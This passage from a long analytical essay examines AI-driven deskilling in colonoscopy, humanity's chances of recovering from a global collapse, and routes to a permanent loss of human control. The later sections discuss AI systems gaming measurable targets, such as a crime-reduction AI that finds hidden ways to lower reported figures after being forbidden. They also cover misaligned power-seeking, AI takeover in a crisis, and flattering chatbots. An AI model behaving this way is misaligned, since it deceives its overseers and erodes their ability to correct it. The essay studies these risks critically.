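The fall in adenoma detection may have causes other than lost skill. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that this time alone could have a significant effect on how many adenomas they found. The doctors may also have hurried because they were busier. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more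 dangerous kind, did not fall, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls difficult to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tracked 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

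| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

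The Norwegian result is encouraging but doesn't settle the question. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The sample was also small, and the data are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors may have improved with practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, although the researchers found no significant effect of time. Some of these doctors also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

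In the Polish row of the table, even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had found without it a few months earlier. They may have become less attentive whether or not the AI was on, or the patients and the workload may have changed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a signal, meaning that it suggests a hypothesis for better studies to test.

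Experiments outside medicine show a similar effect over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved fraction problems, and some used AI for the first twelve. Once the AI was removed, those who had used it solved fewer problems and skipped more than the others. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse when they could no longer ask, and that people who reasoned more for themselves improved more.

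How people use AI seems to affect whether they lose skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students did worse in mathematics after unrestricted use of AI. A version that guided students through the problems largely avoided this harm. The paper also cites work by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss of skill.

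Most of these experiments concern people who are still learning. The effect on them may be the more serious problem in the long run, because a trainee who has always worked with AI may never have learned the skill that a doctor with 28 years' experience could recover.

### Keeping a way to work without AI

Even if its staff keep their skills, an organisation can lose the ability to work without AI by employing fewer of them. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 5.0, and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. Such gains give clinics a reason to employ fewer radiologists. A clinic that cut its radiologists by the same 44% would have 56% of the staff it needed for the usual two readings of each scan. If the AI failed, they could still read every scan once, which is a reasonable fallback for a few weeks. A clinic that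 had cut its staff by 80% could read fewer than half of its scans.

Few figures exist on how many organisations keep a manual fallback and enough people to run it, and individual cases vary. German dairy farmers expected to manage without their milking robots, but many hospitals are poorly prepared to work without their computers. The Iberian grid had black-start plants, which can start without power from the grid, as a fallback, but operators didn't learn that some of them worked poorly until they needed them.

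Regular practice without AI would reveal such problems earlier. The Polish centres switched their AI off on some days for a trial, and any clinic could do the same to measure how well its staff still work without it. If the Polish decline was genuine, this much practice was not enough to prevent it, but the clinics did have the data to detect it.

Giving up AI is easy while the old way of working is still in place. Zhou reports that a unit at Stanford tried a colonoscopy system for three months, found no significant benefit, and stopped using it. Its doctors went on working as before. A unit that had relied on AI for ten years, and had planned its staffing and training around it, would have had more trouble stopping.

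### The case that AI destroys institutions

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, go further than Kasirzadeh or Bales. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities, a free press and democracy. Their definition of an institution includes organisations and also the shared norms that guide how people in a field behave, such as a newspaper's duty to correct its errors.

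Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages these institutions in three ways. When people hand over tasks that demand skill and judgement, expertise declines, and the remaining staff spend their time fixing the AI's mistakes. Automating decisions removes the points where people would have stopped to think or argue, so they get worse at noticing that the institution's rules no longer fit. And people who consult a machine instead of a colleague lose the relationships that make honest disagreement possible.

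Hartzog and Silbey attribute the damage to AI that works as its designers intended. If they are right, the damage is hard to detect, because there is no malfunction for engineers to find. A court that used AI to clear its backlog would look more successful by most measures, while its judges lost the habit of questioning the law.

In *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"*, Perlman (2026) makes what seems the best reply by asking what the original paper compares AI with. Against a baseline, the effects look less inevitable and more dependent on circumstances. People already wait years for a hearing in some courts, and many can't afford a lawyer. For them, the alternative to imperfect advice from a chatbot may be no advice. Institutions can also suppress disagreement without AI, as the Post Office did for nearly twenty years over ordinary accounting software.

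Hartzog and Silbey's account of institutions partly supports the reply. They say the great strength of institutions is their ability to adapt, and cite the March of Dimes, an American charity that set out to cure polio and turned to birth defects after the vaccine succeeded. Universities and courts might adapt to AI too. Hartzog and Silbey would answer that AI weakens the ability to adapt. That is possible, but it depends on how much and how fast AI does so, which an argument from the technology's design can't establish. They also direct their warning at current designs and call for rules to limit the harm, so even they do not treat the outcome as fixed.

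### Relearning before the next crisis

How quickly people could recover a skill depends on whether they ever learned it. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell within three months, which is very little time to forget decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. Habits of attention might return in weeks or months, and the Norwegian results are consistent with that.

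Training somebody from the beginning takes much longer. Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate by Gianotti and colleagues that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies to reach an adequate detection rate in men and 539 in women. At 200 a year, reaching the higher figure would take nearly three years, and experienced doctors would need to supervise the trainees.

The supply of teachers shrinks if no newcomers learn to work unaided. If a tenth of the experienced staff leave each year, about 35% of them would remain after ten years and 12% after twenty. Suppose a country decides to relearn the skill when 5% of its staff still have it, and each skilled person can train one colleague a year. The skilled share would double annually and reach 80% in four years. Starting from 1% would take a little over two years longer. If nobody had kept the skill, people would have to bring in teachers from abroad,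 ask the retired, or relearn it from manuals and by trial and error.

A crisis may come before people finish retraining, and they would then have to respond with whatever skills they had. If serious crises occur at random about once every ten years, the chance of one is about 2.5% during three months of retraining and about 26% during three years. In the repair model where services collapse once a third of them are down, reducing the crews' repair rate from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers that threshold to a fifth. A society with fewer skilled people could therefore fail to recover from a shock it would once have survived, unless help came from outside.

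In most cases, though, lost capacity would slow recovery without making it impossible. A great many people could die during the delay. The loss would be existential only if the delay allowed something irreversible to happen, such as the deaths of the last people who could rebuild, or if the necessary knowledge had disappeared everywhere. Countries adopt AI at different speeds, and books and retired workers preserve much of what employees forget, so an essential skill seems unlikely to disappear completely within a generation. That would be more plausible after several generations in which no one had needed the skill.

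A collapse that shut down the AI would give survivors an urgent reason to relearn the skills they had lost. If the AI systems kept working, people would lack that reason and might not notice the loss until they wanted to overrule one of the systems.

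## Would civilisation recover from a global collapse?

Survivors of a global collapse might fail to rebuild civilisation, even though they would want to. Recovery would require that enough of them stay alive, that their descendants regain agriculture and industry, and that the society they build preserve humanity's long-term potential. People could survive for thousands of years without regaining industry, or regain it under a political order much worse than today's.

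Few researchers have studied this in detail. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else.

### Staying alive

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Rodriguez judged how likely three catastrophes would be to cause extinction within about a generation. She assumed that nearly all of the world's industrial farming, power, water, transport, communications and government had stopped for more than six months.

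| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. She puts the minimum needed for recovery at 100 to 1,000 people, and even a smaller group might recover. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. RAND's researchers were also impressed by how few people the species needs.

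Survivors would begin with the food, fuel and tools left in shops and warehouses. These would last billions of people a year at most, and Rodriguez expects people to fight over them until far fewer people were left. The remaining supplies might then support hundreds of millions of people for up to a decade, giving them time to learn to farm. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and many of them could keep farming.

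Some capable people have also failed to learn what they needed in time to survive. More than 100 well-equipped explorers on the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived comfortably using hunting methods the explorers didn't know. Rodriguez searched a best-selling survival handbook for the knowledge that such expeditions had lacked and found nearly all of it. But someone who has read how to hunt a seal may still fail to catch one.

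Her most persuasive argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and all of them would have to die out. If 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be

$$0.99^{800} \approx 0.03\%$$

or about one in 3,000. As Rodriguez says, this assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', and the true chance is higher if it isn't. Even a small shared danger would matter more than all the separate ones. If there were a 1% chance that something killed every group, such as a long change in the climate, the chance of extinction would be just over 1%, about thirty times higher. On the other hand, a collapse would itself cut many of the connections that let trouble spread, so a crop disease or a local war would reach fewer people than it would today.

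These are Rodriguez's judgements. She reports spending five to ten hours on whether people could survive without modern food, water and power, and one or two hours on whether they would kill one another. She did not account for a second catastrophe.

### Regaining industry

Rodriguez estimated the chance that survivors would regain industry, assuming they had fallen all the way back to hunting and gathering. Her estimate comes from a draft that she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022 with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

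Farming would probably return. People in several parts of the world invented it independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last glacial period, so it seems to need little more than a suitable climate. Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. It may have required extraordinary luck, or other countries might have industrialised independently later if they hadn't copied Britain first. Historians disagree about whether the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrialising.

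The philosopher William MacAskill is also fairly optimistic about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but he concedes in the book's notes that people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 without coming close to industrialising. Nobody knows whether they would eventually have done so. He responds that survivors would probably still have access to knowledge of industrial processes, which the first industrialists had to discover.

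Rodriguez's best guess is that farming societies would take 10,000 years on average to industrialise if they started from nothing, and her pessimistic guess is 90,000. She then estimates how much the survivors' inheritance would speed up or slow down industrialisation.

| Inheritance | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
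| Knowledge in books and old machines | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

This reduces the wait to between 100 and 3,700 years on her best guess, or between 1,000 and 33,000 on her pessimistic one. The remaining danger in her calculation is that a natural disaster kills everybody first. If $T$ is the average wait for industry and $L$ is the average wait for natural extinction, the chance that industry comes first is

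$$\frac{L}{L+T}$$

Our genus, *Homo*, has survived long enough to suggest that $L$ is at least 870,000 years. With that figure, Rodriguez puts the chance of recovering technological civilisation at about 97% if $T$ is 30,000 years and 99.99% if $T$ is 100 years.

That range is narrower than the evidence justifies. Rodriguez calls the largest multiplier, the one for institutions and values, very speculative, and without it the lower figure falls to about 84%. The value of $L$ covers only natural dangers, but survivors might also face weapons left over from before the collapse. If their yearly chance of extinction were one in 10,000, an invented figure, the chance of recovery would be about 75% for a wait of 3,300 years and 25% for a wait of 30,000.

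More seriously, the formula assumes that industry will eventually return unless everybody dies. It leaves out the possibility that a missing resource or a lasting change in the climate makes industry impossible to rebuild, which is what people who fear an unrecoverable collapse have in mind. Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic because extreme global warming could make farming much harder, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

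MacAskill's argument relies less on a single calculation. A Happier World, which makes videos about the book's ideas, summarises the relevant chapter as saying that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, though it could take centuries. That would leave 80 million people, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but with far more knowledge and equipment. The book's notes include a good warning about this comparison, which MacAskill credits to Matthew van der Merwe. A civilisation that shrinks to an earlier size may be less able to survive than the earlier one was, just as 20 kilograms is a healthy weight for a six-year-old but would be fatal for an adult.

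### Books and practical knowledge

Small, isolated populations can lose skills. *What We Owe the Future* gives the example of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its people gradually stopped making bone tools, and had none by about 3,500 years ago. Rodriguez explains that most learners turn out slightly worse than their teachers, and a small group has fewer exceptional learners to make up for the loss. Having an example to copy doesn't always help. The Roman method of making concrete was mostly lost in Europe until 1824, although the Pantheon, built with Roman concrete, was still standing.

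Books are the main reason to expect survivors to do better. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Only a few of these libraries would be needed to preserve the idea that germs cause disease, which would save a great many lives without advanced equipment.

Books are less useful for skills that people learn by practice, such as surgery or toolmaking, but old objects could fill some of the gaps. Engineers took 200 to 300 years to perfect the first precise metal screw thread. Survivors who found one in a ruined workshop could use it to cut more.

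### Fuel and metal

The first industrial societies burned coal that lay close to the surface. People have since used much of it, but enough appears to remain for a society to industrialise again. *What We Owe the Future* estimates that one American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds coal containing about 24 exajoules of energy, more than half of what the world used between 1800 and 1850. The world's remaining surface coal came to about 7,800 exajoules in 2010, slightly more than all the energy people got from fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980.

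These totals don't show whether the survivors would live near the coal, and people are still burning it. MacAskill (2022) noted on Twitter that Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding civilisation, had concluded that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult. Charcoal and water power could replace some of the coal. Argentina and Brazil industrialised mainly on hydropower, oil and gas, but they could buy machines from countries that had already industrialised with coal.

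Metal would be easier to find at first than it was for our ancestors, because survivors could melt down cars and bridges instead of smelting ore. But Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, estimates that much of the metal people have ever refined could corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years. Rodriguez thinks some iron and steel objects would last for thousands of years. Her best-guess range for recovery is 100 to 3,700 years, so the scrap could be plentiful or mostly gone by the time anyone needed it in large amounts.

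Other materials would be harder to obtain than before. People have already dug up most of the sulphur in accessible volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to extract it from pyrite, which takes more chemical processing. Rubber grows in only a few tropical regions, so most survivors would need long-distance trade to get it. These obstacles would slow recovery, but nobody has identified an essential material that survivors could neither obtain nor replace.

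### When a rebuilt civilisation collapses again

A civilisation that recovered could collapse again, and *What We Owe the Future* shows why a first collapse should make people more worried about a second. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that civilisation is sturdy, with a 1% risk of collapse in a century, and a 10% chance that it is fragile, with a 40% risk. They would put the overall risk at about 5%. After a collapse, they should raise the chance that civilisation is fragile from 10% to 82%, and put the risk of a second collapse, once people have regained today's technology, at about 33%. MacAskill says more realistic starting beliefs would change less.

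Arepo argues that each attempt would also be harder, because each civilisation uses up the most accessible resources and leaves its successor with worse ones. A slower recovery means more years in which people have the technology to destroy their civilisation but have not yet spread to other stars, where a single disaster could no longer end everything. If the yearly risk of collapse is $r$ and this dangerous period lasts $N$ years, the chance of getting through it is

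$$(1-r)^N$$

In Arepo's most optimistic case, $r$ is 0.1% and the dangerous period lasts 120 years, of which 80 had passed by 2025.

| Civilisation | Years of danger | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 40 remaining | 96% |
| Rebuilt, no slower than ours | 120 | 89% |
| Rebuilt, 1.4 times slower | About 170 | 84% |
| Rebuilt, 4 times slower | 480 | 62% |
| Rebuilt, 16 times slower | 1,920 | 15% |

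Survivors would have worse prospects even if resources were no scarcer, because they would have to go through the whole dangerous period again. But the model's result depends mainly on how much more slowly they would get through it, which Arepo admits is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. The model also assumes a constant yearly risk, although people who knew how the last civilisation had ended might be more careful.

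After each collapse, humanity might still have some chance of a good future, so no single collapse would be strictly irreversible. But after several collapses, that chance could be close to zero. If the dictatorship in Greaves's example, which has a 1% chance of ever falling, counts as an existential catastrophe, so should a collapse that leaves humanity with a 1% chance of a good future. A fall in that chance from 96% to 84% would be a very serious loss but not an existential catastrophe.

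Ord's estimates seem to include little risk from this kind of decline. He put the existential risks from climate change and nuclear war at about one in a thousand each, far below his figures for engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Arepo infers that Ord thinks mainly of extinction and expects survivors of a lesser catastrophe to recover. If repeated collapse is a serious danger, Ord's figures for climate change and nuclear war may be too low.

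### The politics of a rebuilt society

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, says in a comment on A Happier World's summary that extinction after a collapse and an unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for humanity's progress than today's.

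Belfield's concern is in tension with Rodriguez's largest multiplier. Rodriguez expects recovery to be fast partly because institutions and values tend to outlast disasters. If they do, harmful ones could last too, including any that helped cause the collapse.

Luke Kemp, who studies past collapses, argues in *Goliath's Curse* that inequality and concentrated power weakened ancient states and empires until an outside shock brought them down, and that the collapse usually benefited most of the population, according to the book's publisher, Penguin. Kemp thinks the whole world now lives under a single system of this kind, a "global Goliath", which he describes as humanity's endgame in the interview *'Self-termination is most likely'*. He blames the danger on small, powerful groups that profit from nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and AI, rather than on human nature. *The people's history of collapse*,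 a review of the book, concludes that democratic participation makes societies more resilient.

If Kemp is right, a society that recovered and concentrated power as before would become fragile again. But if recovery took centuries, people would have many chances to replace their rulers before anyone had the technology to stop them.

### The record of past collapses

One objection to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have often collapsed after years of accumulating weakness, and none of those collapses was existential. Kasirzadeh replies that these collapses are a poor guide because today's world is far more interconnected.

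Societies have recovered from enormous losses before. A Happier World notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans but did little lasting damage to Europe's development, and the population recovered within two centuries. The atomic bomb damaged or destroyed about 90% of Hiroshima's buildings, yet some trains and water pumps were running again within days, and the city's population returned to its earlier level within about ten years. But Rome's population, which fell steeply in the fifth century, did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s.

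None of these cases shows what would happen after a global collapse. No past collapse is known to have killed more than a fifth of the world's people, and humanity recovered partly because some places had never collapsed. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and while Rome declined, other cities kept up their trade and learning.

Kasirzadeh is therefore right that tight connections could spread a collapse to every region at once, which would remove the outside helpers who make repair so much easier. But to show that rebuilding would be impossible, Kasirzadeh would also need to identify something that survivors would need and could never replace. A modern chip factory depends on suppliers around the world, but a water mill, a printing press or a steam engine does not. Survivors could start with those and restore wider trade later, as earlier generations did.

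### What an AI-related collapse would leave behind

Nobody has studied recovery from a collapse that began with AI, so most of what follows is conjecture. Much would depend on what else the failure set off. If faulty software shut down the world's services without starting a war, roads, buildings and farmland would be intact and the climate unchanged. That resembles the mildest of Rodriguez's three cases, in which she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If the failure led to a nuclear war, survivors would mainly face the problems of nuclear war.

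Modern societies keep more of their knowledge than any earlier society in a form that people can't read without electricity. Instructions for making a modern drug or repairing a turbine may exist only on a company's servers, and disks decay. Losing these records would probably do the most harm in the later stages of recovery, because printed books cover farming, hygiene and basic engineering. People can also restart some services without records. The Bank of Japan's Hiroshima branch lost most of its accounts in the fire after the atomic bombing, so it let customers withdraw money on their word.

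Printed copies would be a cheap precaution. After the Second World War, according to Rodriguez, Harvard's president asked the university's chief librarian about microfilming the most important printed works and burying about ten copies around the United States. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes. They dropped the plan, partly because they feared a panic and partly because they thought enough university libraries would survive. The second reason is weaker for knowledge that nobody has printed.

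Survivors might also have fewer skilled people to learn from if AI had been doing the work for a generation. The studies of doctors who use AI give only a hint of how large this loss of skill could be. It would mainly affect rich countries and specialised jobs. The first years of recovery would depend most on subsistence farmers, who have handed over very little of their work to AI.

AI could also help. Some models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so a village with a laptop and a solar panel might have a tutor that could explain how to purify water, set a broken bone or build a generator. Survivors of earlier collapses had nothing like it. But the model could give dangerous advice, and if many villages used copies of the same one, they might all get the same bad advice. It could also tell people how to make weapons.

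Help from AI would not last long, because nobody could make new chips and the old computers would gradually fail. Survivors would get the most from it by writing down what they learned and practising it while the machines still worked. A model that kept running for ten years could help for much of the time that Rodriguez expects survivors to live on leftover supplies, when they would most need to learn quickly.

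## Could a broad failure become permanent without a collapse?

Humanity could also lose its future while its power stations, hospitals and farms kept working. The loss could be permanent if people had no say over how society ran and no way to regain it. Bales ends his argument about interacting harms with three routes to such an outcome. A small group of people could gain extreme power, people could lose control to many competing AI systems, or AI systems could take over during a crisis. Each route would leave somebody or something in charge, unlike a simple breakdown of services.

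Bales starts from fairly ordinary conditions, in which no country or company dominates the world, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI pursues a goal without limit. He then lets these conditions break down as the harms build up. The routes therefore begin with widely used AI, even if they end with something more extreme.

Sienicki and Sienicki say that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic means of restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions to pilots, doctors and governments, and this does no lasting harm as long as they can change the rules or choose someone else. For each route to permanent loss, we therefore need to explain why people couldn't take back control.

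### Power in a few hands

On the first route, AI's benefits go mostly to those with the best access to it. Surveillance and autonomous weapons give rulers more control, while disinformation and weakened institutions make it harder for anyone to stop them. Early advantages then lead to further ones. The result could be totalitarian states, a few enormous companies, or a handful of countries with almost all the power. Bales notes that a state might first weaken, allowing an authoritarian group to seize it, and then grow much stronger under its new rulers.

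Past tyrannies have ended partly because rulers depended on other people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Machines doing those jobs might not refuse.

To be permanent, a regime would still have to become extraordinarily stable. If it had, for illustration, a 2% chance of falling each year, it would have only about a 13% chance of lasting a century. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly chance of falling would have to be about 0.01%, 200 times lower. AI might achieve some of that reduction by replacing disloyal soldiers and detecting plots early. A worldwide regime would also have no foreign enemies. But its rulers would still quarrel and die, which could end the regime unless they had instructed AI systems to keep it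 going without them.

A failure could become permanent this way even if the AI had no goals of its own, because it would be serving the rulers' goals. The absence of a hostile AI is therefore no reason to expect recovery.

### Pursuing what people can measure

The second route doesn't require anyone to seize power. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, describes a well-known version in the first of two scenarios in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). He starts from the fact that machine learning works largely by trying many things and doing more of what scores well. This makes AI especially good at goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has helped them find out what is true, and easier to count reported crimes than actual ones.

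Suppose a city uses AI to reduce reported crime. At first the AI sends patrols to the right places, and crime falls. Then it finds that a longer reporting form also lowers the figure, because fewer victims finish it. When officials notice and forbid this, the AI finds a less obvious way to lower the figure.

Christiano describes a failure he calls "going out with a whimper". He expects people to keep up for a while by improving the measures and adding rules. Eventually society becomes too complicated for unaided people to see what has gone wrong. They need AI to correct the measures, but that AI is also pursuing something measurable. Large reforms then meet opposition from millions of systems, each pursuing its own simple target. People may never agree that anything is wrong, because they may really be getting richer.

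In the comments on Christiano's post, Tobias Baumann objects that people and organisations already pursue easily measured goals, and that AI could make this either better or worse. Bales gives several reasons to expect worse: more capable systems would act on a larger scale, their benefits might go to fewer people, and nobody has experience of a society run by AI. These are reasons to expect more harm, but they don't explain why people could never undo it.

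Christiano may agree, since another commenter quotes him as later clarifying that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". On this view, bad measures could lead society into danger, but the loss would become permanent mainly because AI systems sought and kept power.

### When labour, taxes and consent matter less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. They distinguish the influence people exert deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, from the influence people have without trying, because companies and governments can't function without them. They think this second kind is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

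| What people supply | The influence it gives them | What AI could put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | They can strike or work for someone else | AI workers |
| Taxes | Governments need them to be productive | Revenue from AI companies |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let a government fall | Autonomous weapons and surveillance |
| Consent | Widespread protest makes a country hard to govern | Systems that predict and stop unrest |

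In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies serve people because people have money to spend, and people have that money mainly because companies need their work. If AI did the work, companies would have less reason to pay people, and so less reason to serve them.

Competition could push everyone in this direction. A company that checked every AI decision might lose business to one that didn't, and governments would fear falling behind rival countries. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make replacing them more attractive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, suggests this could start earlier, when workers compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work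 reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values before AI fully replaces anyone.

The nearest existing example is a state that lives on oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such governments lose the incentive to look after their people, and proposes taxing AI use before the same happens to governments that depend on AI revenue. The paper overstates the poverty in these states when it says that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich, and their citizens' lack of political power is the better comparison. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which is encouraging for today's democracies, although Norway still needs its people's labour.

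The obvious remedies could shift the problem elsewhere. If the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, imagines many citizens becoming full-time activists, because they could increase their income only by persuading the government to pay their group more. A government that protected its citizens from AI propaganda would gain power over what they read. Giving voters more power would make the state more vulnerable to any person or AI that shaped their opinions.

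Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live comfortably but have little say over what happens. They also describe a worse one, in which AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, and humanity might die out. The milder outcome could still be existential if it lasted, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards the future they wanted.

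The best argument for permanence is that people might lose the means to reverse a failure before they tried to. A general strike today would stop most of an economy. If AI did 95% of the work, the same strike might stop only 5%, unless the rest depended on the jobs people still did. People also might not notice the danger in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns of small losses of control over military systems that people might miss until they had already given up their authority.

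This argument is about incentives, and nobody has yet measured the process it describes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard laws are to understand. They also list as an open research question how much influence people can lose before the loss becomes critical. Until that is answered, nobody can tell whether a given fall in influence is a warning or just means that people have delegated some work.

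### Would everyone lose control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes, argues that some people would probably stay in charge. Wages might disappear, but the income would go to the people who owned the AI. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. The likely result would therefore be an extreme concentration of power. The notes guess that such a concentration, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, is ten times more likely than everyone losing control to AI that does what people intend.

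According to the notes, it is also unclear why the few people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power. They would have superintelligent advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to make a deal with each other.

Kulveit replied in the comments that people can hold formal power without real power. Property rights are worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce them, and the person at the top of a large institution often serves the institution more than it serves them. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, although he no longer decides how to spend it. An AI loyal to a government might serve the government as an institution, while the officials approved whatever the AI recommended.

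Another commenter pointed out that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This weakens the comparison, because it suggests that rulers notice when they are losing power and fight to keep it.

If the critics are right, the second route mostly leads to a few people holding power, as the first does. That makes rule by AI systems less of a worry, but those people could also hold power permanently.

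The more hopeful objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and to use AI to help solve it. The notes also include an attempt at the best case against this view, which was more convincing than expected. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, so companies might stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths, and then nobody would be warned of the problem. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports both sides, since users in a trial liked its flattery, but wider complaints soon led the company to withdraw the flattering version.

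According to the notes, giving decisions to AI might not be a loss, since a well-aligned AI might make better ones. Even then, by Sienicki and Sienicki's test, people would also need a realistic way to take the decisions back if they changed their minds or had misjudged the AI.

### The people who would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh for treating the public as onlookers. He says that in their scenarios each change reinforces the next with little resistance, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

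Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be worldwide. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and rules, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and affect their citizens differently. A country that kept human control could help others regain it, so the loss might not be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this point, fearing that countries that limited AI would become poorer and weaker than those that didn't.

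History gives more support to Jedlička's claim that people will resist than to any hope that they will succeed. He accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Resistance is also likely to work best while employers and governments still need people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest less effective later, so we could learn little from early protests about whether people could reverse a nearly complete loss.

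*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, says humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but they expect officials to rely on AI to advise on laws, draft them and carry them out. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing much. How much they could change would depend on whether a new government could still switch to other AI systems.

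The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) objects from the opposite direction, arguing that the theory relies on today's institutions being responsive enough to correct themselves. If they are less responsive, people have less influence to lose but also less ability to carry out the proposed remedies.

Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major disruption before the technology arrives. If so, the struggle to keep human control might produce the kind of crisis that the third route depends on.

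### An opening in a crisis

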